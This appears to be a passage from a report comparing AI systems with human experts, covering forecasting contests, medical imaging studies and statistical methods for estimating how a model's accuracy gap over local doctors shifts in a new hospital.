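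The result also depends on who is on each team. In summer 2026, the team of ten bots nearly tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points. Wilson reports that four professionals beat every bot in a ranking of individuals, and that professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. The professionals did better when the best person was compared with the best bot than when ten good people were compared with ten good bots.

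Anyone can enter the Cup, and entrants choose how many questions to answer, so a bot's ranking depends heavily on which entrants it is compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, reports that a simple bot running Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have come 33rd among 1,130 people in the spring 2026 Cup, which puts it in the top 3%. It would also have come 33rd among the 54 people who forecast on more than three quarters of the questions, which is below the middle. Its rank was the same in both groups because everyone who beat it was one of those 54, while most of the people it beat had hardly taken part.

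First place in such a contest is partly luck. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports that a Cup has only about fifty questions and that people took the top two places in the spring. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, a bot led with 661 points, and people were second and third with 621 and 588. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes these results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests, even though de Neufville works with Preseen, a company whose AI came third in the spring.

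ForecastBench, a benchmark run by a research group, varies both the questions and the people who answer them. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the rest are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The AI systems had matched the superforecasters on the automatic questions in May, before any of them ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The automatic questions suit a program because it can look up long series and calculate base rates thousands of times, so AI systems would have reached parity sooner on a benchmark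 with a larger share of these questions.

Unlike the other comparisons in this section, this one does not use the same questions for people and current systems, because the superforecasters last made forecasts for the benchmark in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty, but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It also planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. People may have improved since 2024, partly because many now use AI for research.

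Good Judgment, which supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It says language models have not equalled its forecasters in that work, though it describes the sample as small. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its clients' questions may well differ from those on a public benchmark. It also cites the professionals' large leads on Metaculus, but those leads had disappeared by the 2026 results.

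Some questions that matter to decision-makers are missing from all these contests. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on traditional questions, and asks how quickly that success fades on other kinds. One kind is conditional, such as how a certain party winning the next election would change the chance of a stock market crash. If the party loses, nobody learns what would have happened, so neither the human's forecast nor the model's can be scored. For most such questions, the only evidence available is a lead on questions that resolve within a few months, and nobody has yet measured how well that lead carries over.

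## Evidence from hospitals

In the experiments with photographs and texts, people's accuracy mostly stayed the same while the models' accuracy fell. Hospital studies are less consistent, and doctors' accuracy often changes too, because a new setting may give them a patient to examine, an unfamiliar task or easier cases. Many studies test only the model in the second hospital, as Chapagai and colleagues did with chest X-rays, so they can't show how the gap between doctors and models changed.

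### A contest and a clinical trial

In 2018 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) ran a contest for algorithms that sort pigmented skin lesions into seven types, including melanoma, ordinary moles and basal cell carcinoma. Seventy-seven laboratories received 10,015 training images and entered 139 algorithms. Researchers also put 1,511 test images on a website, where 511 people from 63 countries diagnosed them in random batches of 30.

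The 27 experts with more than ten years' experience averaged 18.8 right out of 30. The top three algorithms averaged 25.4, a lead of 22 percentage points. When all the readers were compared with all 139 algorithms, the algorithms led by only 7 points, mainly because the typical algorithm was much weaker than the top three.

The lead was also smaller on images from sources that had supplied no training images. The experts trailed the top three algorithms by 3.6% (interval 0.8% to 6.3%) on those images and by 11.4% (9.9% to 12.9%) on the others. These figures can't be on the same scale as the 22-point lead, because an overall average can't be larger than both of its parts. They can still be compared with each other, and about two thirds of the lead seems to have disappeared when the images came from new sources.

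The dermatologist Scott Menzies and colleagues later tested the contest's winning algorithm and one of their own in specialist clinics. The trial included 172 lesions that doctors had already decided to biopsy or remove. *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence* (Matin and Dinnes, 2023) reports the results.

| | Right, out of 172 | Accuracy | Gap to specialists, points |
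|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 125 | 72.7% | |
| Trial team's own algorithm | 127 | 73.8% | +1.2 |
| ISIC contest winner | 105 | 61.0% | −11.6 |
| Novices (doctors in training) | 90 | 52.3% | −20.3 |

Three algorithms had together led the experts by 22 points, but one of them, the contest winner, was now 12 points behind the specialists. Matin and Dinnes report that this deficit was statistically significant. Its size is uncertain, because the interval would run from about 2 to 22 points if the algorithm's errors were unrelated to the specialists'.

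It would be easy to blame the new images for the reversal, but much else had changed.

| | Website study | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Average of the top three | The winner alone |
| Images | An existing collection | New ones, for a phone-based system |
| People | Experts who took part online | Specialists at work in clinics |
| What they diagnosed from | Images on a screen | The patient in front of them |
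| Lesions | A random draw from the test set | Lesions due for biopsy or removal, all pigmented and over 3 mm, on lighter skin |

The specialists in the trial were also 10 points more accurate than the experts on the website, while the winner scored 24 points below the average of the top three. So about 30% of the 34-point change came from the specialists' higher accuracy. Examining the patient probably helped them, but the lesions may also have been easier to name. The two studies can't separate these explanations.

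Menzies and colleagues' own algorithm tied with the specialists overall, but it did worse on cancers and precancerous lesions and better on benign ones. The specialists named the right type for 62 of the 84 cancers and precancerous lesions, and the algorithm for 53. On the 88 benign lesions, the specialists were right 63 times and the algorithm 74 times. The tie therefore depended on nearly half of the lesions being cancerous or precancerous. If only 10% of the lesions had been cancerous or precancerous, and nothing else had changed, the algorithm would have led by about 10 points while still recognising fewer of those lesions. The tie is also imprecise, because the interval for the algorithm's lead would run from about −8 to +11 points if its errors were unrelated to the specialists'.

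Clinics have to decide how to manage a lesion, which is a different task from naming it. For high-risk patients with many moles, Menzies and colleagues converted the algorithms' outputs into a choice between dismissing, monitoring and biopsying each lesion. Three of the five versions they tried made worse decisions than both the specialists and the novices, although both original algorithms had scored higher than the novices at naming lesions. Menzies and colleagues suggested that a better conversion might be possible. If so, the poor decisions were due to the decision rule rather than to what the algorithms could recognise.

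### The same lesions, with and without the patient

In *Assessment of deep neural networks for the diagnosis of benign and malignant*, Han, Moon and colleagues (2020) came much closer to changing only one condition. They collected 10,426 cases diagnosed by biopsy at Severance Hospital in Seoul, of which 1,222 were cancers. In each case, one of 65 attending physicians had examined the patient and recorded a diagnosis when requesting the biopsy.

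The researchers then drew 1,320 cases at random and divided the photographs among 44 other dermatologists, 30 cases each, with no information about the patients. Their algorithm, trained on images from another hospital and the web, used the same photographs. The table shows how often the dermatologists and the algorithm named the exact disorder in these cases.

| | Accuracy | 95% interval | Algorithm's gap, points |
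|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 49.5% | 46.7% to 52.4% | |
| Dermatologists with photographs only | 37.7% | 34.4% to 40.9% | +11.8 |
| Physicians who examined the patients | 68.1% | 65.2% to 71.0% | −18.6 |

The algorithm's answers are the same in both comparisons, so the reversal, a change of 30 points, comes entirely from the doctors. The two groups were different people with similar experience, averaging 5.7 years after qualification for the dermatologists and 7.1 for the physicians. Most of the difference probably comes from what the physicians could learn by talking to patients, touching the lesions and reading the notes. Some of those notes were referral letters, which may have contained another doctor's opinion. Han and colleagues add that dermatologists aren't used to naming a disorder from photographs alone.

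On the simpler question of whether a lesion was cancer, the algorithm matched the 44 dermatologists. Its sensitivity was 66.9% against their 65.8%, and its specificity was 87.4% against their 85.7%, but neither difference was significant. Over all 10,426 cases, however, the attending physicians did better than the algorithm, with a sensitivity of 70.2% against 62.7% and a specificity of 95.6% against 90.0%. They found about 92 more cancers and raised about 515 fewer false alarms.

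A service whose dermatologists work only from photographs should compare the algorithm with the 44. A clinic where doctors meet their patients should compare it with the 65, even though those doctors had information the algorithm lacked, because the clinic's doctors would have it too.

The list of possible answers also affected the result. The 44 dermatologists chose from the 32 disorders that occurred in the test, while the algorithm could name any of 178. With all 178 options, the algorithm was about 8 points behind the attending physicians in how often its three best guesses included the right answer. When the researchers limited it to the same 32 disorders, it did better than the attending physicians on that measure. A clinic can't know in advance which disorders its next patients will have, so the shorter list makes the algorithm look more accurate than it would be in practice.

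### Photographs from hospitals, patients and Reddit

The team later compared the accuracy of a newer version with that of dermatologists on hospital images and on photographs that patients had sent to a remote dermatology service (Han, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues, 2022, *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier*). The dermatologists' scores come from earlier studies. The team also tested the newer version on photographs from a melanoma forum on Reddit, which six general physicians diagnosed too.

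| Images | Algorithm | People | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 54.5% | 54.2% (dermatologists) | +0.3 |
| Remote dermatology | 46.5% | 60.1% (dermatologists) | −13.6 |
| Reddit, all 1,282 | 39.2% | 36.8% (general physicians) | +2.4 |
| Reddit, 787 of adequate quality | 43.2% | 35.8% (general physicians) | +7.4 |
| Reddit, 495 of inadequate quality | 32.9% | 38.4% (general physicians) | −5.5 |

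The algorithm matched dermatologists on the hospital images but was well behind them on patients' photographs. This was partly because 35 of the 340 cases photographed by patients were disorders it had not been trained on and so could not name. Leaving those cases out would raise its accuracy to about 52%, which accounts for about 5 points of the 13.6-point gap.

On the Reddit collection, the algorithm again matched human accuracy, but only because the comparison was with general physicians. Its own accuracy was lower there than on either of the other collections. Someone who looked only at the gaps between the algorithm's accuracy and human accuracy could easily think it had performed better on Reddit than on the remote service.

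Within the Reddit images, whether the algorithm or the physicians were more accurate depended on the quality of the photograph. The algorithm was 10 points less accurate on inadequate images than on the others (p = 0.0003), while the physicians did about as well on both. On inadequate images, the algorithm was 5.5 points less accurate than the physicians. That figure is based on only six physicians, so its exact size is unreliable, but the change in the gap is large. If these figures held elsewhere, the algorithm and the physicians would be equally accurate in a collection where 57% of the photographs were inadequate, compared with 39% here.

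An app could ask people to retake bad photographs. Han and colleagues mention an automatic filter that rejects half of the poor images and keeps 80% of the good ones. Applied to the Reddit set, it would raise the algorithm's lead from 2.4 points to about 3.8, assuming accuracy within each quality group stayed the same. It would also reject almost a third of all photographs, which seems like a lot for a gain of 1.4 points, although a clearer photograph might help whoever reads it next.

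The algorithm's thresholds didn't transfer well either. The same threshold gave a specificity of 92% on the hospital images from Korea and 52% on a collection from Edinburgh.

### Stroke scans from two manufacturers

A different scanner can have the same effect as a bad photograph. Alis, Yergin and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-vendor performance of deep learning in segmenting acute ischemic lesions on diffusion-weighted*, studied models that outline the area damaged by a stroke on an MRI scan. They gathered scans of 6,937 patients from six hospitals, three with Siemens scanners and three with GE scanners, and trained one model on the scans from each make.

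An outline isn't simply right or wrong, so the study used the Dice score, which measures how far two outlines overlap:

Dice = 2 × (area inside both outlines) / (area of one + area of the other)

If the reference outline covers 100 pixels, the model's covers 120, and they share 90, the score is 180 / 220, or 0.82. Identical outlines score 1. The table gives median scores against outlines drawn by experienced neuroradiologists. One other radiologist outlined all the test scans for comparison.

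| Test scans | Radiologist | Model trained on this make | Model trained on the other make | The same, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 0.868 | 0.858 | 0.756 | 0.846 |
| GE | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.734 | 0.832 |

The radiologist scored the same on scans from both makes of scanner. Each model was within 0.01 of that score on scans from the make it was trained on, and more than 0.11 below it on scans from the other make. A difference in difficulty between the two sets cannot alone explain this, because each model did worse on the set that was new to it. The hospitals differed in more than their scanners, so their patients or scanning routines may also have contributed.

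Neither model had been ahead, so neither lost a lead. But a buyer who had read only the results from familiar scanners would have expected a near tie and got a tool that performed much worse.

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on new data, recovered most of the loss. It took 301 Siemens scans for one model and 397 GE scans for the other. Alis and colleagues call the fine-tuned models non-inferior to the radiologist, but they set no margin. They relied on p-values above 0.05 from a test that treats the two sets of scores as separate samples, even though the model and the radiologist outlined the same scans. The models' medians were still 0.02 to 0.035 lower than the radiologist's, and a paired test might have shown a significant difference in the radiologist's favor.

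The study also left out patients with brain tumours and scans with no visible stroke. The researchers acknowledge that a radiologist would probably handle such scans better than the models, so the near tie on familiar scanners may overstate how well the models compare with radiologists.

### A radiologist whose accuracy fell

The CT study of weakly pumping hearts, used earlier to illustrate McNemar's test, shows a shift in the model's favour. Raikhelkar and colleagues trained their model on scans from Columbia University's medical centre and tested it there and at Weill Cornell Medicine, also in New York. One radiologist read scans from both hospitals.

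The study scored the radiologist and the model on weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for normal and abnormal scans. The radiologist's score fell from 0.802 on Columbia's scans to 0.623 on Weill Cornell's, while the model's hardly changed, from 0.808 to 0.797. The model's lead in accuracy grew from 5.6 to 28 percentage points. The radiologist's error rate more than doubled, from 20% to 43%, too large a change for the choice of scans to explain.

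Unfamiliar equipment is an unlikely cause, because this radiologist worked at Weill Cornell. The radiologist may instead have been more willing to call a scan abnormal in the second set. About 17 of the 100 Weill Cornell scans were abnormal, so at most 17 of the 43 errors were missed weak hearts and at least 26 were false alarms. Radiologists have no settled standard for what counts as abnormal on an ordinary chest CT, because doctors normally measure how well a heart pumps with ultrasound or another dedicated test.

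Calling every scan normal would have produced about 17 errors at Weill Cornell, two more than the model made and 26 fewer than the radiologist made. At Columbia, where about 14 of the 90 scans were abnormal, it would have produced one more error than the model made. On later scans from the two hospitals, the average of the model's sensitivity and specificity was 57% and 56%, when guessing would give 50%. The model's scores do help separate abnormal scans from normal ones, since its AUC was between 0.73 and 0.79 in every test. But its 28-point lead in accuracy greatly overstates how much better it is at finding weak hearts, and a hospital would need both the model's and the radiologist's sensitivity to know whether the model is better at this at all.

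A second radiologist read only the 90 Columbia scans and made 37 errors. At Columbia, the model's lead was therefore 5.6 points over one radiologist and 26.7 over the other. Choosing a different radiologist changed the gap about as much as moving to a different hospital did.

### Mammograms in the United States and Sweden

A model can also do better in a new setting than in the one where it was developed. Schaffter, Buist and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms*, ran a contest using mammograms from Kaiser Permanente Washington, a US health system. They then tested the top 20 algorithms on mammograms from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, which they had withheld from the contestants. The US test set covered 25,657 women and the Swedish set 68,008. In each set, about 1.1% of the women were diagnosed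 with cancer within a year of screening.

To compare an algorithm with the radiologists, the researchers set its threshold so that it found the same share of cancers as the radiologists did, then measured its specificity.

| | Sensitivity for both sides | Best algorithm's specificity | Best algorithm's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 85.9% | 66% to 69% | about 0.86 |
| Sweden | 83.9% | 81.2% | 0.90 |

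The range for the United States covers two versions of the contest. In one, the algorithms could also use earlier mammograms and facts about the patient, but this did not help them significantly.

Schaffter and colleagues report that no single algorithm outperformed the US radiologists. National figures give a rough estimate of the gap. US radiologists recall 9% to 10% of women for more tests, and 4% to 5% of those women have cancer, which implies a specificity of about 91%. The best algorithm's specificity was therefore 22 to 25 points lower. In Sweden the gap was at most 19 points, even if the radiologists there never raised a false alarm. The radiologists' lead was therefore smaller in Sweden, whose mammograms had not been used in the contest.

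The Swedish radiologists' slightly lower sensitivity gave the algorithm a lower standard to match, but this only partly explains the result, because the algorithm's AUC also rose. In Sweden, 87% of the cancers were invasive, compared with 71% in the US test set, and the women had gone longer between screenings, so the tumours may have been larger and easier to see. The algorithms ranked almost the same in both countries, and their AUCs had a correlation of 0.98, so a buyer would have chosen much the same product from either set of results.

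Two features of the study bias the comparison in opposite directions. Choosing the threshold from the test results favours the algorithms, because a hospital has to set the threshold in advance and may set it badly. The answer key favours the radiologists, because it counts a woman as having cancer only if a biopsy found it within a year of the mammogram, and women whom the radiologist recalls are much more likely to have a biopsy. If an algorithm spots a cancer that the radiologist missed, and no biopsy finds it for 18 months, the algorithm's answer counts as a false alarm. This bias may be stronger in Sweden, where the next screening usually came more than a year later.

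### Language models and difficult cases

Unlike the systems above, which each learned one narrow task, general-purpose language models can attempt any diagnosis. Researchers have mostly compared them with doctors on collections of hard cases.

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans to four qualified radiologists, four trainees and five models. The radiologists scored 83%, the trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The tests took place in August 2025, and all five models are now long out of date, so the 53-point gap between the radiologists and GPT-5 is weak evidence about current models.

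The researchers' choice of cases also affects the gap between human and model accuracy. They describe the set as deliberately biased towards difficult cases, but the two radiologists who picked them kept only cases that both had encountered in the past five years and that had a single clear diagnosis visible in the image. These rules select cases that are hard for a beginner but recognisable to an experienced radiologist. A set of cases that experienced radiologists had got wrong would have been just as difficult, but would have produced a much smaller gap.

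The trainees' results also contain a mistake. Their overall score of 45% is lower than their score on any of the three kinds of scan, which range from 53% to 58%. The groups rank in the same order with either set of figures.

Microsoft's diagnostic system, the opening example, had the opposite result on a different kind of hard case. Its test uses 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or the system starts with a short summary and has to request each further finding from a separate language model. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) reports that the version published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 diagnosed 83% of cases correctly, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials diagnosed 36%.

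Further figures come from a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. Physicians scored 22% without reference materials and 36% with access to textbooks and the internet, which cut the system's lead from 61 points to 47. On a separate set of cases from US emergency departments, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%, a lead of 33 points. Most of that further decline came from the physicians, who were 11 points more accurate on the emergency cases, while the system was 3 points less accurate.

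Most of the shifts described so far would not erase a lead of 33 points. The main doubt is whether generalists working alone are the right people to compare with the system. 박 relays a criticism from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this difficult to specialists or teams. A specialist team would need to exceed 83% on the journal cases to reverse the result, and the published comparison can't show whether one would. But the comparison is about right for a rural practice with one generalist, except that few of the practice's patients have illnesses unusual enough for a journal.

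The journal's cases are also public, so the underlying models may have been trained on some of them. That is much less likely for emergency records, which makes the 80% figure reassuring. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish how patients would fare. A study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston should provide better evidence about ordinary hospital work.

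### How often a lead reverses

These studies can't show how often reversals happen, because they don't cover a random sample of the hospitals where a model might be used. Matin and Dinnes report that skin cancer studies using existing images in artificial conditions often favour the AI, while comparisons on data from outside the AI's development more often find humans and the AI about equally accurate. This suggests that the AI's lead often shrinks, but it doesn't show how often a shrinking lead reverses.

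The table splits the change in each gap into the part that came from the model and the part that came from the people.

| Change of setting | Model's accuracy, points | People's accuracy, points | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC contest to clinical trial | −23.7 | +10.1 | +22.2 to −11.6 |
| Photographs alone to examining the patient | 0 | +30.4 | +11.8 to −18.6 |
| Adequate to inadequate Reddit photographs | −10.3 | +2.6 | +7.4 to −5.5 |
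| Hospital images to remote dermatology | −8.0 | +5.9 | +0.3 to −13.6 |
| Heart scans, Columbia to Weill Cornell | −0.6 | −23.0 | +5.6 to +28.0 |
| Journal cases to emergency cases | −3 | +11 | +47 to +33 |

People's accuracy changed by more than 5 points in five of the six rows, and by more than the model's in three. A hospital that tested only the model in the new setting, and assumed that its doctors performed as before, would have misjudged the gap between them by the full change in the doctors' accuracy. Some of these changes arose because different people were tested, but the hospital's estimate would be wrong either way.

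Whether a shift reverses a lead depends on how large the lead was. The 14-point shift in the Microsoft comparison would have reversed a lead of 10 points, but it left a lead of 47 points mostly intact. A large lead can still reverse if the people were poorly matched to the task. The ISIC algorithms' 22-point lead reversed when the doctors were specialists with patients in front of them.

Small test sets can also produce apparent reversals when the setting has not changed. In *Can artificial intelligence pass the Fellowship of the Royal College of Radiologists* (2022), Shelmerdine, Martin and colleagues gave a commercial AI and 26 newly qualified radiologists ten mock exams of 30 X-rays each. One person compiled all ten exams to the same specification. Overall, the AI was 79.5% accurate on the X-rays it could interpret, and the radiologists averaged 84.8%.

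On individual exams, however, the gap ranged from −20 to +12 points. The AI ranked 26th of 27 candidates on the fifth exam and first on the eighth, and it beat the average radiologist on two of the ten. Each exam had only about 26 X-rays that the AI could interpret, so even if its true deficit were 6 points on every exam, chance alone would put it ahead on two or three. The two reversals were therefore probably due to chance, but someone who treated the ten exams as ten hospitals would have mistaken them for real differences between hospitals.

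The deficit also depended on how the examiners treated the 41 X-rays, such as those of the spine and skull, that the AI could not interpret. Leaving them out gave the deficit of about 5 points. Marking them as wrong, as an examiner would mark a person's blank answers, lowered the AI's accuracy to 68.7% and widened the deficit to more than 16 points. The larger figure applies to a hospital that sends every X-ray to the AI, and the smaller figure to one that sends only chest and limb X-rays.

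## Estimating the gap in a new place

A hospital thinking of buying a model can estimate how the model would compare with its own doctors by averaging other hospitals' results, adjusting those results to its own mix of patients, or testing both the model and its doctors on its own cases. The more local data the hospital uses, the less it has to assume about how closely it resembles other hospitals.

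### Averaging other hospitals' results

Suppose five hospitals have compared the same model with their own radiologists and found accuracy gaps of +6, +3, +1, −2 and +4 points. A sixth hospital has no data of its own, so it uses the average, +2.4 points, as its starting estimate.

A random-effects analysis assumes that the true gap differs between hospitals and that the five gaps come from a common distribution. Suppose each hospital tested so many cases that its sampling error is negligible. The standard deviation of the five gaps, 3.05 points, then estimates how much hospitals really differ. With only five hospitals, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78 instead of 1.96:

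average gap: 2.4 ± 2.78 × 3.05 / √5, or −1.4 to +6.2
gap at a new hospital: 2.4 ± 2.78 × 3.05 × √(1 + 1/5), or −6.9 to +11.7

The first is a confidence interval for the average. The second is a prediction interval, which is what the sixth hospital needs. Results from more hospitals would narrow the confidence interval indefinitely, but if the average and the spread stayed the same, the prediction interval would never become narrower than −3.6 to +8.4.

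Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) propose in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis* also reporting the proportion of comparable studies in which a treatment would be expected to help or harm. For the sixth hospital, the equivalent figure is about a 26% probability that its radiologists are more accurate than the model.

Real hospitals test limited numbers of cases, so some of the spread is due to chance. If each gap had a standard error of 3 points, chance alone would produce a variance of about 9.0, and the observed variance is 9.3. The hospitals might then hardly differ, like the ten mock radiology exams in the previous section. Analysts therefore subtract the sampling error before estimating the spread, but five hospitals are too few to estimate what remains accurately. *Random effects meta‐analysis* notes that the conventional method can make results look more precise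 than they are. *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even with prediction intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time on average.

A hospital that was one of the five can get a better estimate by combining its own result with the average, as in the partial pooling described earlier. If each gap had a standard error of 2 points, the hospital that measured −2 would give its own result a weight of 0.57 and estimate its gap at about −0.1. *Study specific prediction intervals for random‐effects meta‐analysis* explains how to calculate an interval for such an estimate, and warns that the intervals perform worse when the data violate the method's assumption of normal distributions.

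All of this assumes the new hospital is like a random draw from the same population as the others. Hospitals that publish comparisons are probably larger and better equipped than most, so the gap at a small rural clinic could easily fall outside the interval.

### Adjusting the results to the local mix

A hospital that knows how common each type of case is among its own patients can reweight an earlier study's results:

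predicted gap = sum over types of (type's share in the new place) × (gap on that type in the old place)

In the earlier example of fractures and lung nodules, reweighting predicted a gap of −2.8 points. The true gap was −4.0, because the model's lead on fractures had also shrunk. Reweighting correctly predicted that the radiologists would be ahead, but it underestimated their lead.

Another way to do the same calculation is to weight each old item by its type's share in the new place divided by that type's share in the old study. Fractures fell from 60% to 20% of the cases, so each old fracture gets a weight of one third and each nodule a weight of 2. Uneven weights reduce precision, so an estimate from 1,000 old items would be about as precise as one from 600 items that already matched the new place's proportions.

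Patients differ in age, sex, reason for the scan and other ways, so a short list of types may not be enough. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh, 2021) describes a method for data that include patient features from both places but true outcomes only from the old one. A statistical model estimates the probability that a patient with given features comes from the new place. Each patient from the old place then gets a weight equal to the odds of coming from the new place. For example, a patient whose features give a 75% probability has a weight of 3. The paper uses these weights to estimate a model's average error, but they also work for estimating the average difference between the model's and the human's correctness labels.

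The method needs two assumptions. The first is overlap: every kind of patient in the new place could also have appeared in the old study. If the study excluded children, a hospital cannot use weighting to estimate how the model compares with doctors on children. It can still work out how badly the model would have to do on children to lose its overall lead. If 15% of the hospital's patients are children and the model leads by 3 points on the adults, the model stays ahead overall unless it trails by 17 points or more on the children.

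The second assumption is that patients with the same recorded features have the same outcomes in both places. For the accuracy gap, this means that the average difference between the human and model correctness labels must be the same in both places for such patients. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, point out that nobody can test this assumption without outcomes from the new place. They suggest calculating how the estimate changes if the assumption is wrong by a chosen amount. In the example with fractures and nodules, the model would match human accuracy only if its deficit on nodules were 3.5 points smaller than in the old study, or its lead on fractures 14 points larger.

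In the 2021 paper, a feature is a prediction error modifier if the size of a model's errors varies with it. The weights must include any such feature whose distribution differs between the two places. For a comparison with doctors, the relevant features are those with which the accuracy gap varies.

The estimate also depends on whether the difference in accuracy or the ratio of error rates stays the same. Suppose doctors in the old study erred on 10% of cases and the model on 5%, and a new hospital knows its own doctors err on 20%. If the difference carries over, the model will err on 15% of cases there and lead by 5 points. If the ratio carries over, it will err on 10% and lead by 10 points. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) develops the ratio version for medical treatments, combining the relative effect from a trial with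 outcomes from the new population. Old data from a single place can't show whether the difference or the ratio will carry over.

Reweighting can also be combined with pooling. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) uses several studies and the features of patients in the new place to estimate a model's sensitivity and specificity there. But patient features provide no information about the doctors. In the Seoul skin study, the 30-point change came entirely from the doctors, so reweighting the patients would have predicted almost none of it.

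### Getting answers only for the disagreements

A local test avoids these assumptions, and it doesn't need a reference answer for every case. Suppose a hospital runs the model on 2,000 consecutive scans while its radiologists read them as usual, without seeing the model's output. Each scan either shows a fracture or doesn't. When the model and the radiologist agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the scan adds nothing to the gap and only the scans they disagree on need a reference answer.

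If the model and the radiologist disagree on 10% of the 2,000 scans, the hospital needs 200 reference answers. Suppose the model is right in 115 of the disagreements and the radiologist in 85. The gap is 30 / 2,000, or +1.5 points, with a standard error of about √(0.10 / 2,000), or 0.7 points. The 95% interval is ±1.4 points, or +0.1 to +2.9. If the hospital had instead obtained reference answers for 200 scans chosen at random, the interval would have been ±4.4 points.

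This test also compares the model with the right people, the hospital's own radiologists, working at their usual pace with the information they normally have. The reference answers need extra care, though, because cases on which a radiologist and the model disagree are likely to be difficult for an expert panel too.

Kuboyama (2026), in *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, tested whether two classifiers can be compared using the correct answers to only the questions on which they disagree. In 108 comparisons of classifiers, those answers settled every comparison of accuracy but none of the comparisons on a measure that penalises confident errors more heavily. The second kind also depends on questions that both classifiers get wrong, because they can make the same error with different confidence.

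*When Disagreement Labels Do Not Identify F1 Rankings* (Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with ten cases, in which classifiers A and B disagree on three. A calls all three positive, B calls all three negative, and only one is positive. B is therefore 10 points more accurate, whatever the true labels of the other seven. But the ranking on balanced accuracy depends on how many of the ten cases are positive. A leads by 12.5 points if there are two, and B leads by 4 if there are four. For F1, the ranking can also depend on which of the seven agreed cases are positive.

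The extra work can be modest. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues studied 3,200 pairs of classifiers on batches of 500 cases. With their best ordering of the cases, an average of 75 answers per pair was enough to guarantee that the chosen classifier's F1 score was within 0.01 of the better one's.

Some researchers fill in the missing information from earlier studies. Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, compared an old and an updated algorithm for checking heart-rhythm recordings from implanted monitors. Of the 4,302 recordings, experts judged only the 307 on which the algorithms disagreed. To calculate the updated algorithm's sensitivity and specificity, the researchers assumed that the old algorithm's figures and the prevalence from an earlier study still held.

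The updated algorithm's estimated specificity was 87.5%, close to the 88.9% measured on a second set of 1,372 recordings that experts had judged in full. However, the old algorithm's specificity on the second set was 81.4%, not the assumed 72.7%. The improvement there was therefore 7.5 points, about half the 14.8 points estimated from the disagreements. Differences between the two groups of patients may explain some of this, but the first set already contained evidence that the assumed figures were wrong. If they had been right, the old algorithm would have classified about 1,240 recordings in that set as negative, but it classified 1,390 that way. A hospital that assumed its radiologists' past specificity still held could likewise misjudge the gap, even with a good estimate of the model's specificity.

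### More than two possible answers

When a question has more than two possible answers, agreements still cancel out, but both sides can be wrong when they disagree. If the model calls a skin lesion a melanoma and the dermatologist calls it a mole, the lesion may be neither. Suppose they disagree on 500 of 2,000 lesions and are both wrong on 200 of those. The hospital needs reference answers for all 500, but only the 300 lesions that one of them got right affect the gap, which has an interval of about ±1.7 points.

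If answers are free text, someone must also decide what counts as a disagreement. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are the same diagnosis, while "pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia" may be, depending on how specific an answer has to be. If a question has more than one right answer, as with the ImageNet photographs that show several objects, the human and the model can disagree and both be right.

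### Checking only what one side flagged

Hospitals rarely biopsy patients nobody suspects of being ill. If they obtain true answers mainly for patients that one side flagged, the comparison has verification bias.

Suppose a model and a radiologist disagree on 200 of 2,000 scans. The radiologist alone flags 120 of these, of which 45 show disease. The model alone flags the other 80, of which 50 show disease. The model is right on 75 + 50 = 125 of the disagreements and the radiologist on 45 + 30 = 75, so the model's accuracy is 50/2,000, or 2.5 percentage points, higher.

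| Which patients get a biopsy | Model right | Radiologist right | Measured gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 125 | 75 | +2.5 |
| Those the radiologist flagged, with the rest counted as healthy | 75 | 125 | −2.5 |
| Those the model flagged, with the rest counted as healthy | 170 | 30 | +7.0 |

If patients get a biopsy only when the radiologist suspects disease, all 50 cases that only the model found count as false alarms. The same bias favoured the radiologists in the mammography contest. Dropping the patients who had no biopsy doesn't solve the problem, because it removes every case the radiologist missed.

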